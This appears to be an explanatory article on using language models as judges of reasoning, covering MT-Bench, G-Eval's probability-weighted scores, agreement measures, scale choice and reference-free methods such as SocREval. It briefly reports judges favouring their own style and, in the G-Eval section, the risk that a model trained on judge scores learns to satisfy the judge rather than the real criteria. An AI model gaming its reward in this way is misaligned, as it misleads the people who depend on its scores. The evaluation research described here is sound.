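# Using language models to judge reasoning: G-Eval, judging without references, and the biases of model judges

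## Deciding what the judge has to decide

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or criticises texts, usually ones that another model wrote. Developers use model judges to rank chatbots, to grade students' solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The judge receives a prompt with the question, the candidate text and instructions, and returns a score, a label or a preference, often with a written explanation. The meaning of the verdict depends on the instructions.

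Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which of two chatbots had better answered an arithmetic problem. In the problem, Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 wrote out the three subtotals correctly, then added them up to $295 and judged the second chatbot correct. When given the problem without the chatbots' answers, it answered $280.

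This is a false acceptance, meaning that the judge passed flawed reasoning. (A false rejection is the opposite error, failing sound reasoning.) The judge made this error even though it could do the sum. Zheng and colleagues attribute the error to the answers in the prompt, which misled the model while it was calculating. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) also describes GPT-4-based maths tutors that solved a problem correctly but failed to find the first wrong step in someone else's solution, and a tutor that got the problem wrong but correctly assessed a correct solution. The two abilities were strongly but not perfectly associated.

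### From word overlap to model judges

Before model judges, researchers often scored generated text with BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference (a correct answer or solution). These metrics are close to useless for judging reasoning. If the reference is "The total cost is $280", the wrong answer "The total cost is $295" shares every word but one with it, while a correct solution in unusual wording shares very little with its reference. Many questions people ask chatbots also have no reference.

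Zheng and colleagues called their alternative "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the name stuck. They were not the first to try the idea, and they cite an earlier blog post of their own and several parallel efforts. G-Eval, a widely used scoring method, dates from the same year. Zheng and colleagues added a systematic comparison with human judgments. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to maths, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. This produced about 3,000 votes to compare with GPT-4's.

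On first-turn questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The common claim that model judges match human agreement rests on these figures. With ties included, and with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, they fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The most important limit for judging reasoning is that the voters were expressing preferences. Agreement with them shows that GPT-4's choices matched people's preferences, not that it can spot a bad inference.

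When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers also showed them its explanation. Voters found the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. These results can't show whether GPT-4 had noticed something the voters had missed or was just persuasive.

### The choices behind a verdict

A pointwise judge scores one text on a scale. A pairwise judge sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing ten systems takes 45 judgments per question and comparing a hundred takes 4,950. Pointwise judging needs only one judgment per system, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences and that absolute scores may drift when the judge model changes. In their data, when both formats produced a clear winner on a first-turn question, GPT-4 picked the same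 winner 97% of the time. With ties included, the two formats agreed 70% of the time.

A more basic difference for reasoning is that a pairwise verdict cannot fail both answers. In the bookstore case, $295 was the better of the two totals because it was closer to $280, so the choice was defensible even though the stated reason was false. Checking whether a solution is right requires an absolute judgment. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges marking human solutions, similarly assigns pairwise judging to collecting preferences and pointwise judging to grading and educational feedback.

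The judge may also work with or without a reference. Zheng and colleagues tried three prompts on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6. When it solved the problem in a separate conversation and its solution was added to the judging prompt as a "reference", wrong answers passed in 3 trials. Twenty trials is very few, and the reference was only the judge's own earlier answer, not one certified as correct. By the stricter definition, the judge was still working without a reference, from the question and the candidate text alone. Some material has no suitable reference answers, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) leaves one of its datasets out of the reference-based tests for this reason.

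The designer also has to choose which qualities the judge should assess. The default MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a single verdict. Zheng and colleagues listed combining these qualities as a limitation. A judge could follow that prompt correctly and still prefer a detailed wrong solution to a terse correct one. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on training models with rewards for both steps and answers, uses an auditing prompt that focuses on the reasoning. It tells the judge to ignore writing style, check the reasoning chain (the written steps by which a model reaches its answer) one step at a time, and name the earliest flawed step. If any step is invalid or unsupported, the judge must mark the reasoning as flawed, even when the final answer is right.

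That prompt is much clearer but still somewhat vague. It has the judge count skipped intermediate steps as a flaw, and every proof skips some. How much a writer may leave out is a convention that varies with the audience, so two careful graders could apply the same instruction and disagree.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A judge that checks only the final answer can miss bad reasoning, because unsound steps sometimes lead to correct answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how often this happens. They took a small model trained with rewards only for correct final answers, and had four annotators examine its correct answers for bad reasoning. The flaws were sorted into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was ignoring a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.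 In other cases the model tested a formula for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluded that it held for every n, or assumed without justification that a triangle was equilateral, and the assumption happened to fit. Some errors did not affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. Another example is simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though cancelling digits is not a valid method.

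The "miracle steps" of the title are cases where the working goes off course and the right expression then appears without justification. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer, so they made it answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. They took this as a sign that memorisation contributes. That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and 64 guesses give the model many chances to include the right answer.

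Grading by final answer can therefore greatly overstate how well a model reasons. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the small model had 1,024 attempts at each problem. It produced at least one verified solution for 26.7% of the problems, and counting final answers alone would have added another 31.2 percentage points. Stronger models from 2025 also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers to them were all unsound, this was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of the 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. Because the questions were selected this way, these fractions are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

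The absolute-value solution should pass if the judge's job is to decide whether the answer is right, but not if its job is to decide whether the argument is sound. Using more capable judges would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from the instructions.

### What mechanical checks can settle

Some questions do not need a model judge. The simplest mechanical check is answer matching, in which a program uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matching programs on maths problems. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, typically because of format or units. For example, they did not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", or 0.5π with 90°. On the hardest dataset, the programs rejected up to 22%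 of correct answers. These figures rely on GPT-4o's verdicts about which answers were correct, which agreed very closely with human verdicts on 1,000 examples. Because matching checks only the final answer, it accepts a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

Code offers a richer check because a computer can run it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups execution with answer matching as feedback grounded outside the model, and describes model judges' scores as proxies for the intended goal. Running a program against a set of tests shows how it behaves on those tests, but not how it behaves on other inputs or whether the programmer's explanation of why it works is correct.

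Proof assistants go furthest in checking reasoning by machine. In Lean, the best known, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, acceptance means that the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Users still have to check the list of axioms for anything unexpected, since an unfinished proof shows up there as an extra axiom. The kernel checks only whether the theorem has a valid proof, and the manual treats what the theorem's statement means as a separate question.

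The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of check. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. One part of the certificate was not mechanical, because it relied on experts in Lean and number theory to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.

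The certificate settles whether the theorem is true, but Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that it does not explain the proof and that Alpöge published no version for people to read. Even when a readable version exists, a Lean check may not cover it, so the theorem can be secure while the written argument remains unexamined. In an October 2026 paper that Torres summarises, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof.

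Model judges can help assess arguments written in ordinary prose. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A proof assistant's kernel cannot check such a document. Within about eight hours, several readers had reported problems in it that they had found with the help of AI models. That is far faster than human refereeing, but somebody still has to check whether each reported problem is real.

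### Four meanings of "objective"

People who ask whether a model's verdict is objective may mean any of four things. This division is provisional and isn't standard in the literature.

- There is a fact for the verdict to match. The books cost $280 whatever anyone thinks. Nothing comparable settles which of two blog posts about Hawaii is more engaging.
- The verdict repeats. The same judge with the same prompt and text gives the same result on another run.
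- The verdict stays the same when irrelevant features change, such as the order of two answers or their length. GPT-4 already fell short here in the MT-Bench study.
- The verdict does not depend on who wrote the text, whether the judge learns this from a label or favours a style like its own.

Authorship is strictly another irrelevant feature, but it has its own entry because it is much harder to test. Swapping the order of two answers leaves both intact, but it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without also changing how good it is. Zheng and colleagues gave this as a reason they could not run a controlled test of whether judges favour their own answers.

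The first sense describes the question and the other three describe the judge, so a factual question can still get a poor verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024) consists of pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct and the other is not. A judge built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, picked the correct answer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Conversely, a judge can satisfy the other three senses and still be worthless. One that rejects every proof is perfectly repeatable, ignores length and favours no author. A measure of accuracy has to be able to detect such a judge.

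### Measuring agreement

Suppose that 100 proofs include 70 flawed ones. The judge that rejects everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, which sounds respectable. A second judge actually discriminates:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Flawed proofs | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

It judges 24 + 56 = 80 proofs correctly, so its plain agreement is only ten points higher than that of a judge that does nothing.

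Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on sound items and its accuracy on flawed items. The reject-everything judge gets 0% on sound items and 100% on flawed ones, which averages to 50%. The second judge gets 24/30 and 56/70, both 80%, so its balanced accuracy is 80%.

Cohen's kappa takes another route and subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If p is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

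κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The second judge accepts 38% of the proofs, and 30% of all the proofs are sound. Random verdicts in those proportions would match the truth with probability 0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.548. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.56. For the judge that rejects everything, chance agreement is 0.70, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Bland's textbook section *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a similar example, in which an observer who always answers "No" agrees with a colleague 80% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Likewise, if chance agreement between two non-tied votes in MT-Bench is 50%, then 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70.

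Kappa depends on the mix of items, as Bland also describes. If the second judge graded 100 proofs, 95 of them flawed, and was still 80% accurate on both flawed and sound proofs, its balanced accuracy would stay at 80% but its kappa would drop from 0.56 to about 0.22. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa for this reason and, more basically, because it measures consistency between two raters. They see no reason to correct for chance where the truth is known, and they recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, with 1,000 responses of which 8.3% broke a rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, and another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The first of these had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%) but lower plain accuracy (85% against 90%).

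Their argument is convincing for estimating how often different models misbehave, but it doesn't establish that the first judge is better for every use. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, and someone who screens proofs before publication may mind a false acceptance far more than a false rejection. It is safer to report both rates next to any average. Kappa is still useful where no certain truth exists, as when two human examiners mark the same scripts. The problem mostly goes away in pairwise tests, where the correct answer is as likely to be first as second, so plain accuracy is enough.

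For marks on a scale, the measure of agreement should account for the size of each disagreement, since giving 6 out of 7 where an examiner gave 7 is a smaller mistake than giving 0. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so the penalty for giving 0 is 49 times the penalty for giving 6.

Rank correlation measures only how well two orderings agree. Suppose an examiner ranks four proofs A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which is calculated from the differences between the ranks, is 0.8. Both equal 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They suit a leaderboard,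 where order matters, but are a poor guide to whether a judge can be trusted to pass or fail a proof, because a judge that gives every proof two marks too many still has a perfect rank correlation.

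## Writing the criteria and the scale: how G-Eval works

G-Eval is a method for pointwise judging without a reference. Liu, Iter and colleagues designed it at Microsoft to score summaries and chatbot replies (*G-EVAL*, 2023). The user writes a task description and a criterion, and the model expands the criterion into a list of steps. The final score is the average of the marks the model might give, each weighted by its probability.

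An earlier method, *GPTScore* (2023), scores a text by how probable a language model finds it after a suitable instruction. It calculates this from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. GPTScore assumes that better texts are more probable. This is doubtful for reasoning, because a common mistake can be more probable than a correct proof that takes an unusual route. G-Eval instead shows the model the text and asks for a number.

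### The prompt

The G-Eval prompt for judging the coherence of a news summary starts with the task, which is to rate one summary on one metric. It includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing", which was probably written for human raters. The prompt then defines coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as building from sentence to sentence rather than being a heap of related facts.

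Each G-Eval prompt covers one criterion, whereas the default MT-Bench prompt asks for a single verdict on six qualities. In the example in the paper's opening diagram, an article says that the former footballer Paul Merson resumed a row with Andros Townsend after Townsend came on late in a match. The summary wrongly says that Merson came on. G-Eval gives the summary 2.59 for coherence, but that score doesn't cover the error, which falls under a separate criterion, consistency with the source.

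Next, the user adds the heading "Evaluation Steps" and lets the model continue. For coherence, GPT wrote three steps: read the article and identify its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The model writes these steps from the task description and criterion alone, and the same list goes into the prompt for every text. Liu and colleagues call this list a "chain of thought", which can mislead readers today because the term usually means reasoning written out for the problem at hand, and G-Eval's judge writes nothing about a particular summary before scoring it.

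Later papers use the name more loosely. *AXIS* (2025), a paper on explaining anomalies in time series, has a "G-Eval" prompt that tells the judge to analyse each response step by step against an expected answer. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) keeps G-Eval's weighted score but gives the judge a reference. A result reported "with G-Eval" may therefore come from a judge that reasons before scoring or uses a reference.

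The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form that reads "scores ONLY", followed by "Coherence:" and a blank. The next token should therefore be the score, so the model's probabilities for that token are its probabilities for each possible score.

### The weighted score

The simplest approach would be to keep the digit the model writes. Liu and colleagues found two faults with this. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a 1 to 5 scale, so the scores hardly vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties. G-Eval's remedy is to compute

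score = Σ p(s) × s,

where s runs over the marks on the scale and p(s) is the model's probability for that mark. Suppose the judge gives two texts these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest mark | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Text B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

Text A scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2, and text B scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5. The most likely mark is 3 for both, so a judge that reports only that mark would give them the same score. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that keeping only the most likely score from a distribution can hide differences in how the judge assessed two texts.

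Averaging also loses information. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeMoE* that on a scale of 1 to 3, a judge that puts equal probability on 1 and 3 gives the same weighted score as one that puts all its probability on 2. This matters more for a proof than for a summary. Suppose a proof has a gap that may be fatal or harmless, and a judge gives a 50% probability to a score of 1 and 50% to a score of 5. The weighted score is 3, which suggests a mediocre proof, even though the judge gave that score no probability. For reasoning, it is safer to keep the whole distribution, or to ask a yes-or-no question and report the probability of "yes".

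GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1, where the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, and used the frequency of each mark to estimate its probability. Sampling adds noise to the score. For text A, the variance of a single mark is 0.1 × 1.2² + 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the standard error of an average of 20 marks is 0.6/√20, or about 0.13. For text B, the standard error is 0.15. The gap of 0.7 between the two texts is much larger than these errors. But if two texts with similar spreads differed by only 0.1, averaging 20 samples for each would put them in the wrong order roughly three times in ten. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

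### What the tests in 2023 found

The main test used SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with word-overlap metrics, with GPTScore and with UniEval, a smaller model trained to evaluate texts by answering questions about them. These are the average correlations with human ratings:

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
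|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| GPTScore | 0.417 | not given |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.377 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.320 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5, no weighting | 0.346 | 0.317 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, no generated steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, no weighting | 0.502 | 0.446 |

With GPT-4, the generated steps and the weighting each added very little. Removing the steps lowered the average Spearman correlation by 0.014, and removing the weighting lowered it by 0.012. In either case, G-Eval kept about two-thirds of its lead over UniEval. (The four Spearman figures for the full method average 0.523, not the published 0.514, so the true gains may be nearer 0.02.) The steps helped mainly with fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.455. Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401, perhaps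 partly because its token probabilities were available and GPT-4's were not.

GPT-4's Kendall correlations are lower with weighting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties. A small example shows how breaking ties can lower the correlation. Suppose people rank four summaries W, X, Y, Z from worst to best, and a judge scores them 3, 3, 4, 4. Four of the six pairs are in the right order and two are tied. The common version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties shrinks the denominator and gives 4/√(6 × 4), or about 0.82. Now suppose weighting breaks one tie correctly and the other wrongly. Five pairs are right and one is reversed, so tau falls to 0.67, although the judge did no worse than chance on the two pairs it had tied.

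Spearman's coefficient would also fall in this example, from 0.89 to 0.80. It rose slightly in the real data, so the decimals probably carried some information about quality.

On Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, against 0.417 for UniEval. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, G-Eval averaged 0.611 with GPT-4 but only 0.461 with GPT-3.5, against 0.575 for UniEval. The paper's sample prompt for this kind of test barely resembles G-Eval, since it has no generated steps or scale, only a question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency.

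None of these tests involves judging reasoning. QAGS comes closest, but the judge only has to compare a claim with a given passage. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises is a different task, and a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings of summaries gives little idea of how well a judge would do it.

### Human summaries and GPT-3.5's

Liu and colleagues also checked whether G-Eval favours machine-written text. They used an existing set of news summaries in which annotators had compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores whether people preferred them, rated the two equally, or preferred the human summaries. All the averages lay between 3.75 and 4, so the gap was never more than a quarter of a point.

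The paper suggests two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. The annotators barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance, as kappa does) of 0.07. With agreement that low, it is hard to call GPT-4 wrong for disagreeing with them. But noisy human labels do not explain why GPT-4 had the same preference in every group.

The other explanation is that the judge and the writer may share an idea of what makes a good summary. The experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that GPT-3.5's summaries really were slightly better. It also doesn't strictly test self-preference, since the judge and the writer were different models. Liu and colleagues were most worried about using such scores as a training reward, because a model could then learn to satisfy the judge's criteria at the expense of the real ones.

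### Writing the criteria today

Anyone using G-Eval should read the generated steps before running it, because an error in them affects every score. In the paper's opening diagram, the third step gives a scale of 1 to 10 on which 5 is the highest mark. The version in the appendix has the correct scale. In the appendix's prompt for engagingness, the steps include giving a brief explanation, but the form is for scores only. A model that follows the steps may put a word where the scoring program needs a digit.

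Clear criteria seem to matter more than any other part of the prompt. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a judging prompt and measured GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on a varied set of tasks. The correlation was 0.666 with the full prompt, 0.638 without the reference answer, 0.591 without the criteria and 0.487 without either. Describing only the marks 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, so the designer doesn't have to define the difference between a 3 and a 4.

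They also compared a judge that wrote feedback on each response with one that gave only a score. The feedback made almost no difference with the full prompt (0.666 against 0.664), but it helped when the prompt had no criteria or reference (0.487 against 0.422). The feedback concerned the particular response, so this differs from G-Eval's own comparison. But it suggests that writing matters most when the judge has to work out what to look for, and generated steps may well help for the same reason.

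More detailed instructions do not always work better. On Topical-Chat, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores more consistent across prompts. But when Liu, James and colleagues tried three wordings on two small open models, the rubric-style wording did worse than the plain one in all 12 settings.

A more detailed prompt can also change which errors a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, so testing a new prompt only for accuracy would miss the change in errors. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false acceptances, compared with 52.4% with the longest prompt,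 which had principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Most of the "true" labels came from the judges' own consensus, so the accuracy figure may be too high, but the shift towards strictness appeared in nine of the ten models.

### Choosing the scale

Recent studies disagree about the best scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls if a judge marks everything too high or too low. Agreement between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. But on the items from MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale. Each source supplied only 25 items, so the results for individual sources are rough.

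Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and found that finer scales did slightly better. Converted to a 7-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 for scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. Judges using the −3 to 3 scale in particular rated toxicity too high, probably because 0 looks like "neutral" when it is supposed to mean halfway to extremely toxic.

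Liu, James and colleagues tried five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of dataset and small open model. Each range was the best in at least one combination. When they chose the range and scoring rule using a separate set of human-rated examples, the average Spearman correlation on new items was 0.187, only slightly higher than the 0.181 from always using 1 to 10. Always using 1 to 5 gave 0.149.

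There is probably no best scale. A sensible approach is to pick a short scale whose end points can be described in words, check it against some human ratings, and then keep it unchanged, since scores from different scales are not interchangeable. In Li and colleagues' data, the same model often rated summaries and open-ended answers inconsistently across scales.

### Does weighting still help?

A later study found a clearer benefit from weighting than the small gains in the original paper suggested. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used pairs of answers with a known preference to compare two ways of scoring: taking the average of the judge's distribution and taking its most likely mark. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases, and the gains were largest on reasoning questions. When the judge scored answers one at a time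 without writing an explanation, using the average raised accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 64.8% to 81.9% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely marks on a 9-point scale tied for 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those. A tie earns half a point, so breaking ties alone should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0. When GPT-4o was asked for a mark out of 99 instead, its most likely marks still tied for 20% of pairs, apparently because it kept reusing a few numbers.

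Anyone who reads the marks' probabilities directly should check that they add up to 1. OpenAI added probabilities to its chat interface after G-Eval appeared, and OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns them for up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Some of these tokens may not be marks. Suppose the marks 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.08 is on other words. G-Eval's formula gives 2.92, and dividing by 0.92, the marks' total probability, gives the correct average, 3.17. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) rescales this way, and asks the model for only a score so that the relevant token is easy to find.

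### Models that reason first

Many current models write a long reasoning chain before they answer, which causes problems for G-Eval. The provider may withhold the probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get them by turning reasoning off, but not while also requiring a fixed output format. Short output limits also fail, as in *SLMJury* (2026), where judges that always reason used up their 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

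Even when the probabilities are available, they may be uninformative because the text the model writes before the score has already settled the mark. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that with reasoning switched on, three models put nearly all their probability on a single mark. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in GPT-4o, where a brief explanation before the score cut the distribution's spread from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length.

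The uncertainty is now in the reasoning. *G-VEval* (2024), a metric for image and video captions, expresses this by averaging the score over all the reasons the judge might have written, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a judge notices a flaw in a proof in half its runs and gives the proof a 2, but misses the flaw in the other half and gives it a 5. Each run looks certain, but the expected score is 3.5. The only way to discover this is to run the judge again from the start. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4, though for a different reason.

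Yamauchi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores correlated better with human scores when they averaged five samples (0.666) than when they took the majority score (0.647) or a single score at the most deterministic setting (0.635). Five runs may be enough to compare systems over many texts, but not to judge one proof. In the example above, the standard deviation is 1.5, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.67.

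Turning reasoning off restores the spread, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it usually improved scores too. But those judges were older models writing brief explanations. Long proofs are different, because a judge that must give its mark immediately can't check the steps first.

### Weighted scores for reasoning

Liu, James and colleagues included a set of 151 reasoning chains with human quality ratings. Their prompt asked small open models for one overall score covering correctness, completeness and coherence. The best single judge's correlation with the human ratings was 0.26 on a 1 to 5 scale and 0.08 on a 1 to 10 scale. These correlations are far below G-Eval's on summaries, but the set is too small and the judges too weak to support a general conclusion.

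A yes-or-no verdict avoids combining different qualities in one mark. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, G-Eval's formula gives the probability of "yes". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, used this score to have three open models check their own solutions to maths problems. They compared it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity while it was judging. When a reviewer could look at only the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores, the probe caught more errors in all six tests, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. So the models' internal activity contained information about errors that the probability of "yes" did not. A probe requires access to the model's internals and solutions already marked right or wrong, and the probes did worse when moved to a different set of maths problems.

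## Judging reasoning when there is no reference answer

G-Eval works without a reference because a news summary has no single correct version. A maths or accounting problem usually does have a correct answer, but somebody has to work it out and write it down. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, and each took about an hour to write and check. Using a model's answers as references is cheaper, but those answers can be wrong. The same researchers checked the 40 maths and reasoning references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

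Comparing reasoning with a correct reference solution can be misleading, because a problem may have more than one valid solution. In one school maths problem, two girls each take 1/6 of 24 litres of water, a boy takes 6 litres, and the question is how much remains. One solution subtracts 4 + 4 + 6 from 24 and gets 10. Another treats the boy's share as a quarter of the water, so 1 − 1/6 − 1/6 − 1/4 = 5/12 remains, and 5/12 of 24 is 10. The number 10 is a fair reference for both, but a step-by-step comparison of the two solutions will show almost no overlap. The problem is worse for proofs, which have no final number to check.

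Before model judges, researchers built specialised metrics for reasoning chains. ROSCOE (Golovneva et al., 2022) scores qualities such as logic, informativeness and fluency, and some of its metrics work without a reference. ReCEval (Prasad et al., 2023) measures whether a chain is correct and informative. Both rely on models fine-tuned on human-written reasoning chains, so they still need human work and are awkward to apply to new kinds of problems.

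### SocREval

He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, skipped the fine-tuning and asked GPT-4 directly. Their plain prompt asks whether a response answers the question "in a well-justified manner" and requests an overall score from 1 to 5. They then tried three additions, which they named after strategies in the Socratic method:

- Definition: take both the explanation and the answer into account.
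- Maieutics (helping someone bring out what they already know): analyse the response in words before scoring it.
- Dialectic: write your own response to the question first, then take it into account.

The full SocREval prompt uses all three. The judge writes its own response, then an analysis that draws on that response, then the score. The prompt also includes one worked example to set the output format.

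The test data came from ROSCOE, for which experts rated reasoning chains by GPT-3 family models. He and colleagues used 200 chains from GSM8K (school maths word problems), 151 from e-SNLI (whether a short description supports a claim), 210 from DROP (questions about details in a passage) and 195 from Cosmos QA (commonsense questions about everyday situations).

They measured agreement with Somers' D, which is related to Kendall's tau. Somers' D is the share of pairs of chains the experts rated differently that the judge puts in the same order, minus the share it reverses. Pairs that the judge ties count toward neither share. The average over the four datasets rose from 0.40 with the plain prompt to 0.58 with the full one. If ties count as half right, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 70% to 79%.

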